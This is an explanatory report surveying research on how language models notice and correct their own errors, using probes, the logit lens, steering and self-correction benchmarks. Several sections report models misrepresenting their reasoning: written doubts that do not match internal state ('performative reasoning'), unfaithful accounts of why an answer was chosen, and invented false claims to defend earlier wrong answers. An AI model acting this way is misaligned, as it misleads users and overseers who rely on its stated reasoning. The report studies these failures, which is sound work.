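| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.3% | 0% | 43% |

Guesses about letters go wrong because the model's input doesn't contain the letters as separate items. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, receives "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". On AIME 2024, a direct accuracy of 3.3% means one correct answer out of 30 problems.

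For every model on every task, including English letter counting and AIME 2025, traces were 15% to 43% longer when the guess was further off. Hard questions could explain this, because they might produce both bad guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues reply that the models took about as long to reach an answer however far off the guess was, and that the extra length came afterwards. They marked the point where a model reached its answer at the earliest passage containing the final answer, so any wrong answer it later replaced counted as work before that point. The result concerns how long a model keeps checking an answer it will eventually give, and doesn't show how often it writes a wrong guess first.

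The AIME figures also have two weaknesses that the letter-counting results do not. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and trace lengths vary by thousands of tokens, so most of those differences could be due to chance. AIME answers also range from 0 to 999, and $D$ tends to be larger when the answer is a large number.

### Changing the guess

To test whether the guess causes the extra checking, Dang and colleagues ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, they let the model reason until it had produced its answer, deleted the question from the prompt and let it continue. The model wrote 31% to 53% less after that point, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 36.7% to 46.7% (three more problems solved). They attribute the gains largely to traces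 that would otherwise have repeated themselves endlessly.

This shows that having the question in view keeps the model writing after it reaches an answer. It doesn't show that the guess has this effect, because a model without the question also has nothing to check its answer against. Comparing questions with near and distant guesses gives better evidence. On Chinese letter counting, traces with distant guesses were about 294 tokens longer than the others before the question was deleted, and about 110 tokens longer afterward. Deletion shortened the text after the answer by 36% overall. A uniform cut of that size would have left a difference of about 190 tokens, so deletion seems to have had a larger effect where the guess and the result disagreed.

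In the other experiment, they changed the guess itself. They took the 500 Chinese letter-counting questions on which the model's guess was closest to its reasoned answer. For each question, they wrote 50 versions of a false statement, such as one giving the wrong number of r's in a word, and trained the model further on them before asking the original questions. As a control, they trained the model on false statements about other words. They also did the reverse with true statements on the 500 questions where the guess was furthest off.

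| Further training | Trace length, in tokens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| False statements about the tested words | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| True statements about other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| True statements about the tested words | 412.1 | 76.6% |

The statements contained no reasoning and no guidance on when to check an answer, yet they changed how long the model reasoned. The controls went through the same kind of training, so the difference must come from what the model had learned about the particular words. This is the strongest evidence for the proposal, but it comes from one fairly small model on one simple task.

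After training on false statements about the tested words, the standard deviation of trace length was 478 tokens, compared with 147 in the control, so a minority of very long traces probably accounts for much of the increase in length. Accuracy also fell by six points, or about 30 questions out of 500. The model usually corrected the planted answer while reasoning, but it sometimes gave that answer as its final one.

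Dang and colleagues then looked at attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Just before the model wrote a word such as "wait", its attention to the question, averaged over layers 21 to 30 of 48, was more than four times as high as at other points in the trace. They suggest that the question brings back the guess at that moment. But attention to the intermediate counts rose as well, and a model checking whether it had counted the right letter would also need the question. The measurement shows where the information comes from, but not whether the model uses it to check the work or to bring back the guess.

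Dang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the model's most common direct answer, a number from 1 to 5, from its activations on the question. The probe was right 85% of the time, and 72% of the time when trained on activations from the middle of the trace, just before the reflection words. The most common direct answer was wrong for half of the test questions, so a probe that had only picked up the correct count would have scored about 50%. The direct answer therefore seems to remain readable in the model's activations long after the reasoning has begun, although that alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

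### A symbol that does not exist

There is also a way to look at partly formed predictions without training a probe. A model turns its last layer's activations into next-token probabilities with a fixed calculation. The logit lens, from the post *interpreting GPT*, applies that calculation to the activations of an earlier layer, as though the model had to choose its next token there. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, the probabilities are

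$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

LayerNorm rescales the activations, $W_U$ scores them against every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. According to *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* (Oliver's Notes), early layers often give common or locally plausible tokens, middle layers may show partial hypotheses, and late layers usually settle on the token the model writes. *interpreting GPT* calls the view partial, and reading it as a record of thought would overstate what it shows.

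Dang and colleagues used the lens to search the traces for numbers that the model was not about to write. Numbers near its direct guess turned up more often than average. This is weaker evidence than the probe result, because the model is more likely to guess 4 when the correct count is 4 or close to it, so the numbers could reflect the correct count instead of the guess.

The logit lens also helps explain a strange chatbot failure from 2025. When people asked for the seahorse emoji, chatbots confidently said yes, gave the wrong animal, then apologised and gave another wrong animal, sometimes for many lines. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse. Get Info's *Long time no sea* reports finding an early one outside Unicode, but a chatbot could not have used it. Theia Vogel, whom heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes as a self-declared independent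 AI researcher, used the lens to analyse the failure in a post on her site, vgel.me.

*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Vogel for why the models say that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people believe it does, and the models may have learned this from their writing. Or people and models may both infer it from the many other sea creatures in Unicode. The Unicode authorities rejected a proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018.

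Neither suggestion accounts for the loop. For that one has to follow the output step. Brian Huang, whose explanation *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes, starts with an ordinary word. To write "hello", a model must build up activations similar to the vector that represents the token "hello" at the output. For an emoji it does much the same by combining a subject with the idea of an emoji. Roughly,

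$$h \approx v_{\text{seahorse}} + v_{\text{emoji}}, \qquad \text{next token} = \arg\max_t \; u_t \cdot h$$

where $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$. With "horse" in place of "seahorse", the best match is the horse emoji. With "seahorse" there is no exact match, but the calculation still has to return something, so it returns a near neighbour such as a horse or a tropical fish.

The activations represent a seahorse emoji quite well, so there may be no sign of an error before this point. The mismatch appears only when the model processes the chosen emoji as part of the text on its next pass. The context now introduces a seahorse emoji but shows a fish, so an objection is a likely continuation. The model then tries again, builds nearly the same activations and produces another neighbouring emoji.

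In this report's terms, the loop contains revisions but no correction. The model is right to reject each symbol, but it replaces each one with another wrong symbol. Writing more symbols can't help because the vocabulary doesn't contain the right one, so the model can only get out of the loop by taking back its original yes.

Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen offered another explanation in a blog post, which Know Your Meme summarises in *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*. He thinks the "sea" in "seahorse" leads the model to marine emoji, which resembles Huang's account, but he attributes the correction to a pattern in the training data, where texts often make a statement and then correct it. One could test this by asking for emoji that exist, such as the horse. If the model corrects itself because it has processed a mismatch, it should not do so after producing the requested emoji, but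 if it is following a verbal pattern, it might.

### Whether models can say which source won

DeepSeek-R1's remark that it remembered two r's sounds like a report of a conflict between memory and reasoning, but such remarks may not be reliable. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested eight model configurations on a related conflict, between what a model learned in training and a document that contradicts it. The configurations included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with reasoning on and off).

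Of the 200 factual questions, 100 were about things with many Wikipedia page views and 100 were about things with few. Jeripity Venkata had earlier found that models tend to keep their own answer about famous things and follow the document about obscure ones, so page views served as an outside estimate of how firmly a model had learned a fact.

For the obscure questions, Jeripity Venkata compared two ways of presenting the false document. In one, the model's own answer came first and the user then mentioned a source that contradicted it. In the other, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

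If the written reasoning reflected which source the model followed, it should differ between the two replies. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the remaining texts were, on a scale where 1 means that their numerical representations point the same way. Reasoning for opposite answers scored 0.784, reasoning for the same answer scored 0.817, and texts about unrelated questions scored 0.140. After subtracting the score for unrelated texts, reasoning for opposite answers was still about 95% as similar as reasoning for the same answer.

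In one example, a false document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts about his comets and his guitar teaching under both prompts, but partly accepted the claim under one and rejected it under the other. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer, although it had only 12 pairs of responses in which the answer changed. In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o cited specific facts when the user mentioned a source that disagreed, and admitted uncertainty when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge.

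Each model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5 before answering. On obscure questions, models gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the fact before seeing the document. The correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings, so the ratings only weakly reflected the strength of the models' own knowledge.

The similarity scores depend largely on topic and on which facts a text mentions, so a single decisive sentence would hardly affect them. The analysis also left out replies that matched neither answer, which made up 22% to 51% of replies to the obscure questions, depending on the model. The opposite answers came from separate conversations with different instructions, so no model changed its answer midway. The study gives a reason to distrust a model's account of why it chose an answer, but it doesn't show what happens inside a model during a correction.

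### Competing knowledge, extra computation or habit

When a model corrects itself, it may have computed the right answer only while generating the extra tokens. Or "wait" may be a learned phrase that appears whether or not anything in the model is in conflict. A self-correction therefore does not necessarily reflect a contest between pieces of knowledge, in which the right answer was already in the model and at first lost to the wrong one.

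Looking for the right answer inside the model before it has worked through the question can help show whether that answer lost out to a wrong one or had yet to be computed. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) did this for factual questions with Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. It applied the logit lens at the end of the subject's name and recorded the highest rank the true answer reached in any layer. In some failures the true answer never came near the top, so the model seems not to have retrieved it. In others it ranked high, but a later attention step failed to select it. Only the second kind of failure fits the idea that a model has the right answer but gives the wrong one.

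Letter counting looks more like computation. Dang and colleagues took 100 questions on which the model usually guessed 2 but the correct answer was 3. They stopped the trace after each sentence, asked for the answer and compared the probabilities of the two numbers. On average, the guess had no visible influence after one step, in which the model spelled out the word. Spelling out the word gives later passes separate letter tokens to count, which the original input did not provide.

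On questions where the guess was especially strong, though, the probability moved from 2 to 3 gradually, over several sentences. Unless the model just took longer to spell those words, a stored guess seems to have competed with a newly computed result. The model still had to work out the right answer before that answer could compete. The AIME problems are consistent with this, since the most common direct answer was almost never right, although the right answer may still have been somewhere among the 64.

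The case for habit starts with experiments in which researchers add the "wait" themselves. *One Weird Trick for Better Reasoning* describes s1, a model that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained to reason with only 1,000 examples. When s1 was about to stop, they forced it to write "Wait" and continue, and it performed better. No conflict inside the model had prompted the word, so the benefit must have come from what the model wrote next.

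Adding "Wait," can prompt a model to reflect even without reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested OLMo-2 models at several points during their initial training on ordinary text, and found that the word was enough to get even partly trained models to reflect on faulty reasoning. The habit may also have spread through newer training data. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* on gwern.net lists an essay by Maini (2025) that uses the seahorse emoji to trace reasoning-style text in the data behind GPT models.

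But habit alone can't explain the experiment with planted statements. A model that wrote "wait" at a fixed rate would not have reasoned longer after learning a false count for the word it was asked about. Habit still seems to play some part, because Dang and colleagues found a little reflection even when the guess and the result agreed, and much more when they did not. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, likewise link the activations just before "wait" to the kind of reasoning that follows it.

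Ward, Lin and colleagues, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, offer a clue to how habit and internal state fit together. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version before training in reasoning. They used the base model's activations to compute a steering direction for backtracking. Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model evidently already represented something relevant, and the later training connected it to backtracking. On this account, the model learned to say "wait" and also learned when to say it.

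## How does a model detect that its answer is wrong?

If a model has learned when to say "wait", its activations must differ between answers it will retract and answers it will keep. Yang and Jia looked for that difference in ordinary models without reasoning traces, using wrong answers that conflict with facts the same model can state correctly.

Yang and Jia asked models some questions that call for a person who meets two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. Other questions name a celebrity's parent and ask for the child, which models get wrong far more often than the reverse question. They then asked the model separate questions about each of its answers. If it had answered "Hillary Clinton" to the New York question, they asked where she was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's own replies contradicted it, for instance by giving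 a different birthplace.

In one experiment, researchers placed a wrong answer at the start of each model's reply and let the model continue. They counted it as a retraction if the model said right after the answer that the answer did not meet the request. Retracting is easier than correcting because the model doesn't have to supply a better answer. Even so, the models retracted few of the wrong answers.

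| Model | Retracted, two-condition questions | Retracted, celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

When these models retracted an answer, the answer was wrong in 77% to 99% of cases. The larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers to two-condition questions. Retraction rates are not fixed properties of a model, since they also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began with "Can you name" but only 6% when it ended with "Just name one".

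### Belief and retraction

Yang and Jia trained their true-or-false probe without any retractions. They call its score the model's "belief" in an answer. In practice, a high score means that the activations resemble those that follow a true answer. To see how well a low score predicts retraction, they used a standard measure called AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{retracted}} > s_{\text{kept}})$$

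Here $s$ is one minus the belief score, and the formula compares a randomly chosen retracted answer with a randomly chosen kept one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

The belief score predicted retraction much better than it predicted whether an answer was right. After a wrong answer such as "Hillary Clinton", the activations often resembled those after a correct one. The model could give her birthplace when asked, but that knowledge had little effect on its assessment of the answer it had just written.

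Uncertainty doesn't explain the retractions either. Yang and Jia tried three measures of it, based on token probabilities and on how much five sampled answers differed, and got AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.533, where 0.5 is chance.

When Yang and Jia subtracted the belief direction at the last token of the answer, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 93% of its wrong answers to two-condition questions, and when they added it, the retraction rate fell below 1%. But subtracting the direction did not help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Only 52% of the answers it retracted were wrong, and since half of the test answers were right, it must have retracted about 87% of the right ones too.

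Steering affected retraction partly by changing whether the model kept writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after the answer in 74% of cases. Subtracting the belief direction lowered this rate to 0.2%, and adding the direction raised the rate to 99%. A model that continues often mentions the person's birthplace or profession, which may reveal that the answer doesn't fit the question. Yang and Jia tested this by adding "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue. Without steering, this raised the share of wrong answers that the model retracted from 26% to 57%.

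Continuing to write after an answer did not always help, however. Adding "is" made almost no difference on the celebrity questions. On two-condition questions, Qwen2.5 7B almost never stopped right after its answer, but it retracted only 11% of its wrong answers.

Steering also changed what later tokens received from the answer through attention. Attention uses weights, which set how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors, which hold the information each token passes on. Yang and Jia copied one part at a time from a steered run into an unsteered one, with "is" added in both. Copying the weights of the most affected attention heads raised retractions only from 57% to 59%. Copying the value vectors raised them to 98%, as much as full steering did. On the celebrity questions, copying the value vectors also had a large effect, but a smaller one than full steering (56% against 82%).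 Steering therefore causes retractions mainly by changing how the answer is represented, and much less by making later tokens attend to it more.

Training can also make a model's beliefs about its answers more accurate. Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". On new two-condition questions, the trained model rejected 85% of the wrong answers, and 78% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The original probe now tracked correctness better, and the original belief direction still controlled retraction. The training seems to have brought the model's assessment closer to its knowledge, at least for questions like those in its training.

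### Three measures of confidence

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model detects an error with the same signal that produced the answer. They drew on neuroscience's distinction between first-order and second-order systems. In a first-order system, the signal that selects the answer also sets the confidence in it, so a model that always picks the most probable token will favour the answer it gave. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and can reject it. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, where someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

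They tested Gemma 3 27B and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA. The model gave a short answer and rated its confidence with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, it then saw the question with its own answer and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it gave what it now considered the correct answer. Kumaran and colleagues compared three possible predictors of what the model would do:

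- Token probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in the first answer.
- Stated confidence is the label that the model chose.
- The internal signal is what a probe reads from the activations at the line break after the answer, in the checking prompt.

A model's activations at a given position depend only on the text up to that point. The request to check comes after the line break, so anything the probe finds at the line break was present before the model processed the request.

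Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but flagged only about 31% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after the second attempt. Qwen flagged about half of its errors, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They analysed only the neutral cases, because the model rarely changed its answer in the others. The table gives AUROCs for the wrong first answers. "Detection" means the model flags the answer as wrong, and "repair" means a changed answer is right.

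| Model and task | Outcome | Token probability | Stated confidence | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | Detection | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | Repair | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | Detection | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | Repair | – | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, MNLI | Detection | – | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, MNLI | Repair | – | 0.53 | 0.86 |

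Token probability is almost no help in predicting which errors a model will flag. Stated confidence is a better predictor on trivia, and the internal signal is the best by a wide margin. When right answers are included, stated confidence outperforms token probability less consistently. For Qwen, token probability then predicted the Y or N slightly better (0.75 against 0.70).

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Kumaran and colleagues trained the probe to predict the model's Y or N from thousands of numbers, whereas stated confidence is a single label. The probe also tracks the model's verdict more closely than it tracks the truth. For Gemma, its score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model preferred Y to N, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. When Gemma confirmed a wrong answer, the internal signal usually favoured that answer too, so the model had not internally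 identified most of the errors it missed.

Predicting whether a model will correct a wrong answer is much harder than detecting that the answer is wrong. When Gemma changed a wrong trivia answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time, whether or not the model had flagged the old one. Neither token probability nor stated confidence predicted which changes would succeed. The internal signal did, but only weakly. Its AUROC of 0.61 means it would rank a successful change above a failed one 61 times in 100.

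Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. On MNLI, Gemma chose the right label in 90% of cases after flagging and changing a wrong answer. That figure is weaker support for the conclusion than it looks, because a model that rejects "neutral" has only two labels left, and choosing between them is quite different from finding a missing fact.

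The signal also predicted repair well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma reviewed wrong trivia answers written by GPT-4o. But Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly itself, so many of these repairs only required it to give its earlier answer again. Gemma rejected these answers more readily than its own errors, and more readily still when they were less plausible. (How much depends on who appears to have made the error is a separate matter.)

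To test whether the model uses the signal, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the activations. They measured detection by comparing the share of right answers that the model confirms, $H$, with the share of wrong answers that it confirms, $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so $d'$ is zero when the model confirms right and wrong answers equally often. On 1,000 questions, Gemma's $d'$ was 1.17. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the numbers representing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, $d'$ fell to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the drop.

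Removing the line-break activations from an otherwise intact run had no effect. The last token of the answer carries much of the same information, and removing the activations at both tokens did more damage in the middle layers than removing those at the last answer token alone. The line break therefore carries enough information for the model to detect many of its errors, but the model can also detect them without it. Qwen showed the same pattern.

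### Doubt in long reasoning traces

A reasoning model has more chances to reconsider, but its written doubts may not reflect internal uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice set that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions.

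Three methods were used to try to predict the model's eventual answer at many points in each trace. A probe read the activations so far, the model was made to answer immediately, and another language model read the unfinished trace and judged whether the first model had settled on an answer. All three predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were quite accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. This fits the idea that the model makes a quick first guess, although here it usually kept that guess. For example, when a question asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave over 90% to one option from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

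On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved over the trace. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader of the text improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

They report that backtracking and similar changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The detailed results support a weaker claim. They separated out the 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. A language model then counted three kinds of change in the text.

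| Change, per 1,000 steps | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 |
| Sudden realisation | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 45 |

The confident traces contained nearly half as many apparent second thoughts per step as the other traces. This is evidence that second thoughts aren't just a habit unrelated to the model's internal state. But the confident traces still contained many of them, so a "wait" alone doesn't show that the model was in doubt.

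Sometimes the text and the probe's prediction change together. On a question about the output of a Python 3 program, DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards an answer based on Python 2. At step 38 it considered how the versions differ and corrected itself in the text, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between shifts in the probe's leading answer and written changes of course. They looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points and for written changes within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as otherwise, but this was not the case on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the shift. The pattern also depended on the chosen window and threshold, so these data cannot establish whether the model detects a problem before or after it writes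 "wait".

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that models often keep reasoning after an answer can be read from their internal states. They tested nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average.

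Li and colleagues recorded 168,302 mismatches, and in 58.0% of them the internal probability hardly changed while the trace continued. They call these "confabulated steps" and tested whether the text in them mattered. Cutting a trace at one of these steps left accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. Much of this text therefore seems unnecessary for the final answer.

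The study provides less evidence about how models notice errors, because its measure tracks only the correct answer. A model firmly committed to a wrong answer therefore appears uncommitted. If its text never mentions the correct answer either, the measured commitment and the text agree, and the steps count as aligned. Some results also vary in ways that are hard to attribute to reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 90% for the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 but 19% for the 14B version.

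On GPQA-Diamond, however, agreement was between 70% and 81% for all nine models. This is consistent with Boppana and colleagues' finding that the text follows the model's internal state more closely on hard questions. Their comparison of confident and less confident traces is more relevant to self-correction, because their probe can detect that a model has committed to an answer even when that answer is wrong.

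### Returning to the question

A model may also detect an error simply by processing what it has written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving models 38 requests for explanations and steering their activations towards unrelated concepts at every token. They found the steering directions with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that often have recognisable meanings.

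In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, even though the steering was still active. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all steered responses. Four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of responses. No restarts occurred in 7,892 responses without steering, so the steering must have triggered them. But the count includes only explicit restarts, so it might miss cases where a smaller model returned to the question without one.

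McKenzie and colleagues then gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Steering made correction less likely. In the same test, the steered model tried to correct itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. The off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a correction, and the model did not need to detect altered activations.

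Staying on topic after a correction is a separate problem, because the steering keeps pushing the model away. The model might stay on topic by continuing the on-topic text it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the steered model an on-topic opening of matching length and comparing its continuation with what the model wrote after a natural correction. Both stayed on topic better than steered text with no such opening, but the improvement was 2.1 times as large after a natural correction. Recent on-topic text therefore explains roughly half of the recovery.

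Something else must explain the rest. Natural corrections occur only in responses where the model restarted, and the steering may have affected those responses less. That could account for the difference without a mechanism that monitors the model's own thoughts.

McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, so they have some causal role. About half were more active when the text was on topic, so the features do not simply detect off-topic text.

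Prompting or training can also make a model restart more often without making its restarts more likely to improve the answer. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction had a similar result.

### Limits of probes and steering

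Kumaran and colleagues found information that a probe could read but Gemma apparently did not use. The probe could predict Gemma's Y or N from several tokens after the line break as well as from the line break itself. But when the researchers restored the original activations at two of those later positions, the model recovered none of its ability to detect errors. Probing alone would have made these positions look as important as the line break.

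Steering may change more than the property the direction is named after. Yang and Jia's belief direction also controls whether the model stops writing, and stronger steering made one model write "Nope" immediately after its answers. They computed the direction partly from wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo, so it may also reflect how those answers differ from what the model would write.

A test on school-level mathematics problems shows how much effect a disturbance alone might have. Yang and Jia took 188 incorrect solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and marked the first wrong token in each. In one problem, a download had to restart, but the model counted only the remaining 60%. When they subtracted the belief direction around the first wrong token, the model's solution included downloading the whole file again.

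This steering led to a right answer on 37.8% of the 188 problems. But adding the belief direction, which should have made the model more committed to its error, still led to a right answer on 17.6%. Some solutions may therefore have improved just because any change to the activations made the model reason differently. The difference of about 20 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of lowering belief.

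Most of these experiments used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B are larger, but Boppana and colleagues observed their activations without steering them. Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. For example, Llama 3.1 70B retracted wrong answers about twice as often as the 8B version, and the belief probe predicted its retractions less well. Yang and Jia suggest that a larger model may mix more features within each layer, which would make belief harder to isolate with a simple probe.

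## Why do models leave standing errors that they can recognise?

Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, and the models still left most of them uncorrected. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, the second about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third about whether a list of 12 one-way flights linked two cities.

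ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with yes or no over 95% of the time, before any working. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%. Both then supported their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. Across all three sets of questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

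Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for a model making up false statements to support an earlier wrong answer. They suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text consistently. Once a model has wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a number is prime, an invented factorisation fits the text better than a retraction.

A model inclined to answer "no" would also have scored high percentages, because the claims tested were false. The follow-up questions were also easier than the original ones. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 takes one division, whereas showing that 9677 is prime takes many.

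Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors. Both models answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. A mistake in the middle of the reasoning can therefore start a snowball of errors, just as an early "yes" or "no" can.

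### The same error in two places

For his Self-Correction Bench, Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as in the example where 1 + 1 is 3. He measures how much the position of the error matters with this formula:

$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

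On one set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn. This gives a blind spot of $1 - 0.019/0.652 = 0.97$, where 0 would mean that the position of the error made no difference.

The benchmark has three sets of questions. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into the solutions of 1,313 grade-school word problems. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems, with solutions that contain real errors made by language models. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without reasoning traces and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer, averaged over all 14.

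| Question set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" gives no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors.

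Some of the best evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a reasoning trace. Without one, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own turn, averaged over the three sets. It recovered from 79.3% with "Wait" added, and from 89.4% with a reasoning trace. The trained model was the same in all three cases, so the difference lies in how it continues, not in what it has learned.

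The effect also appeared in two models from Anthropic, one of the few companies that let outsiders write the start of a model's reply. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

Moving the error from the user's message to the model's own turn changes both the role it is attributed to and its position in the conversation, so the experiment doesn't establish that models trust their own words more than other people's. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem again without examining the mistake, but when the error is in its own turn, the reply may look finished and the model can stop. Jia and Mu had their models continue the same text because a new turn would let a model work out the answer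 again from the question. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate role from position, and he limits his claim to "conversational role".

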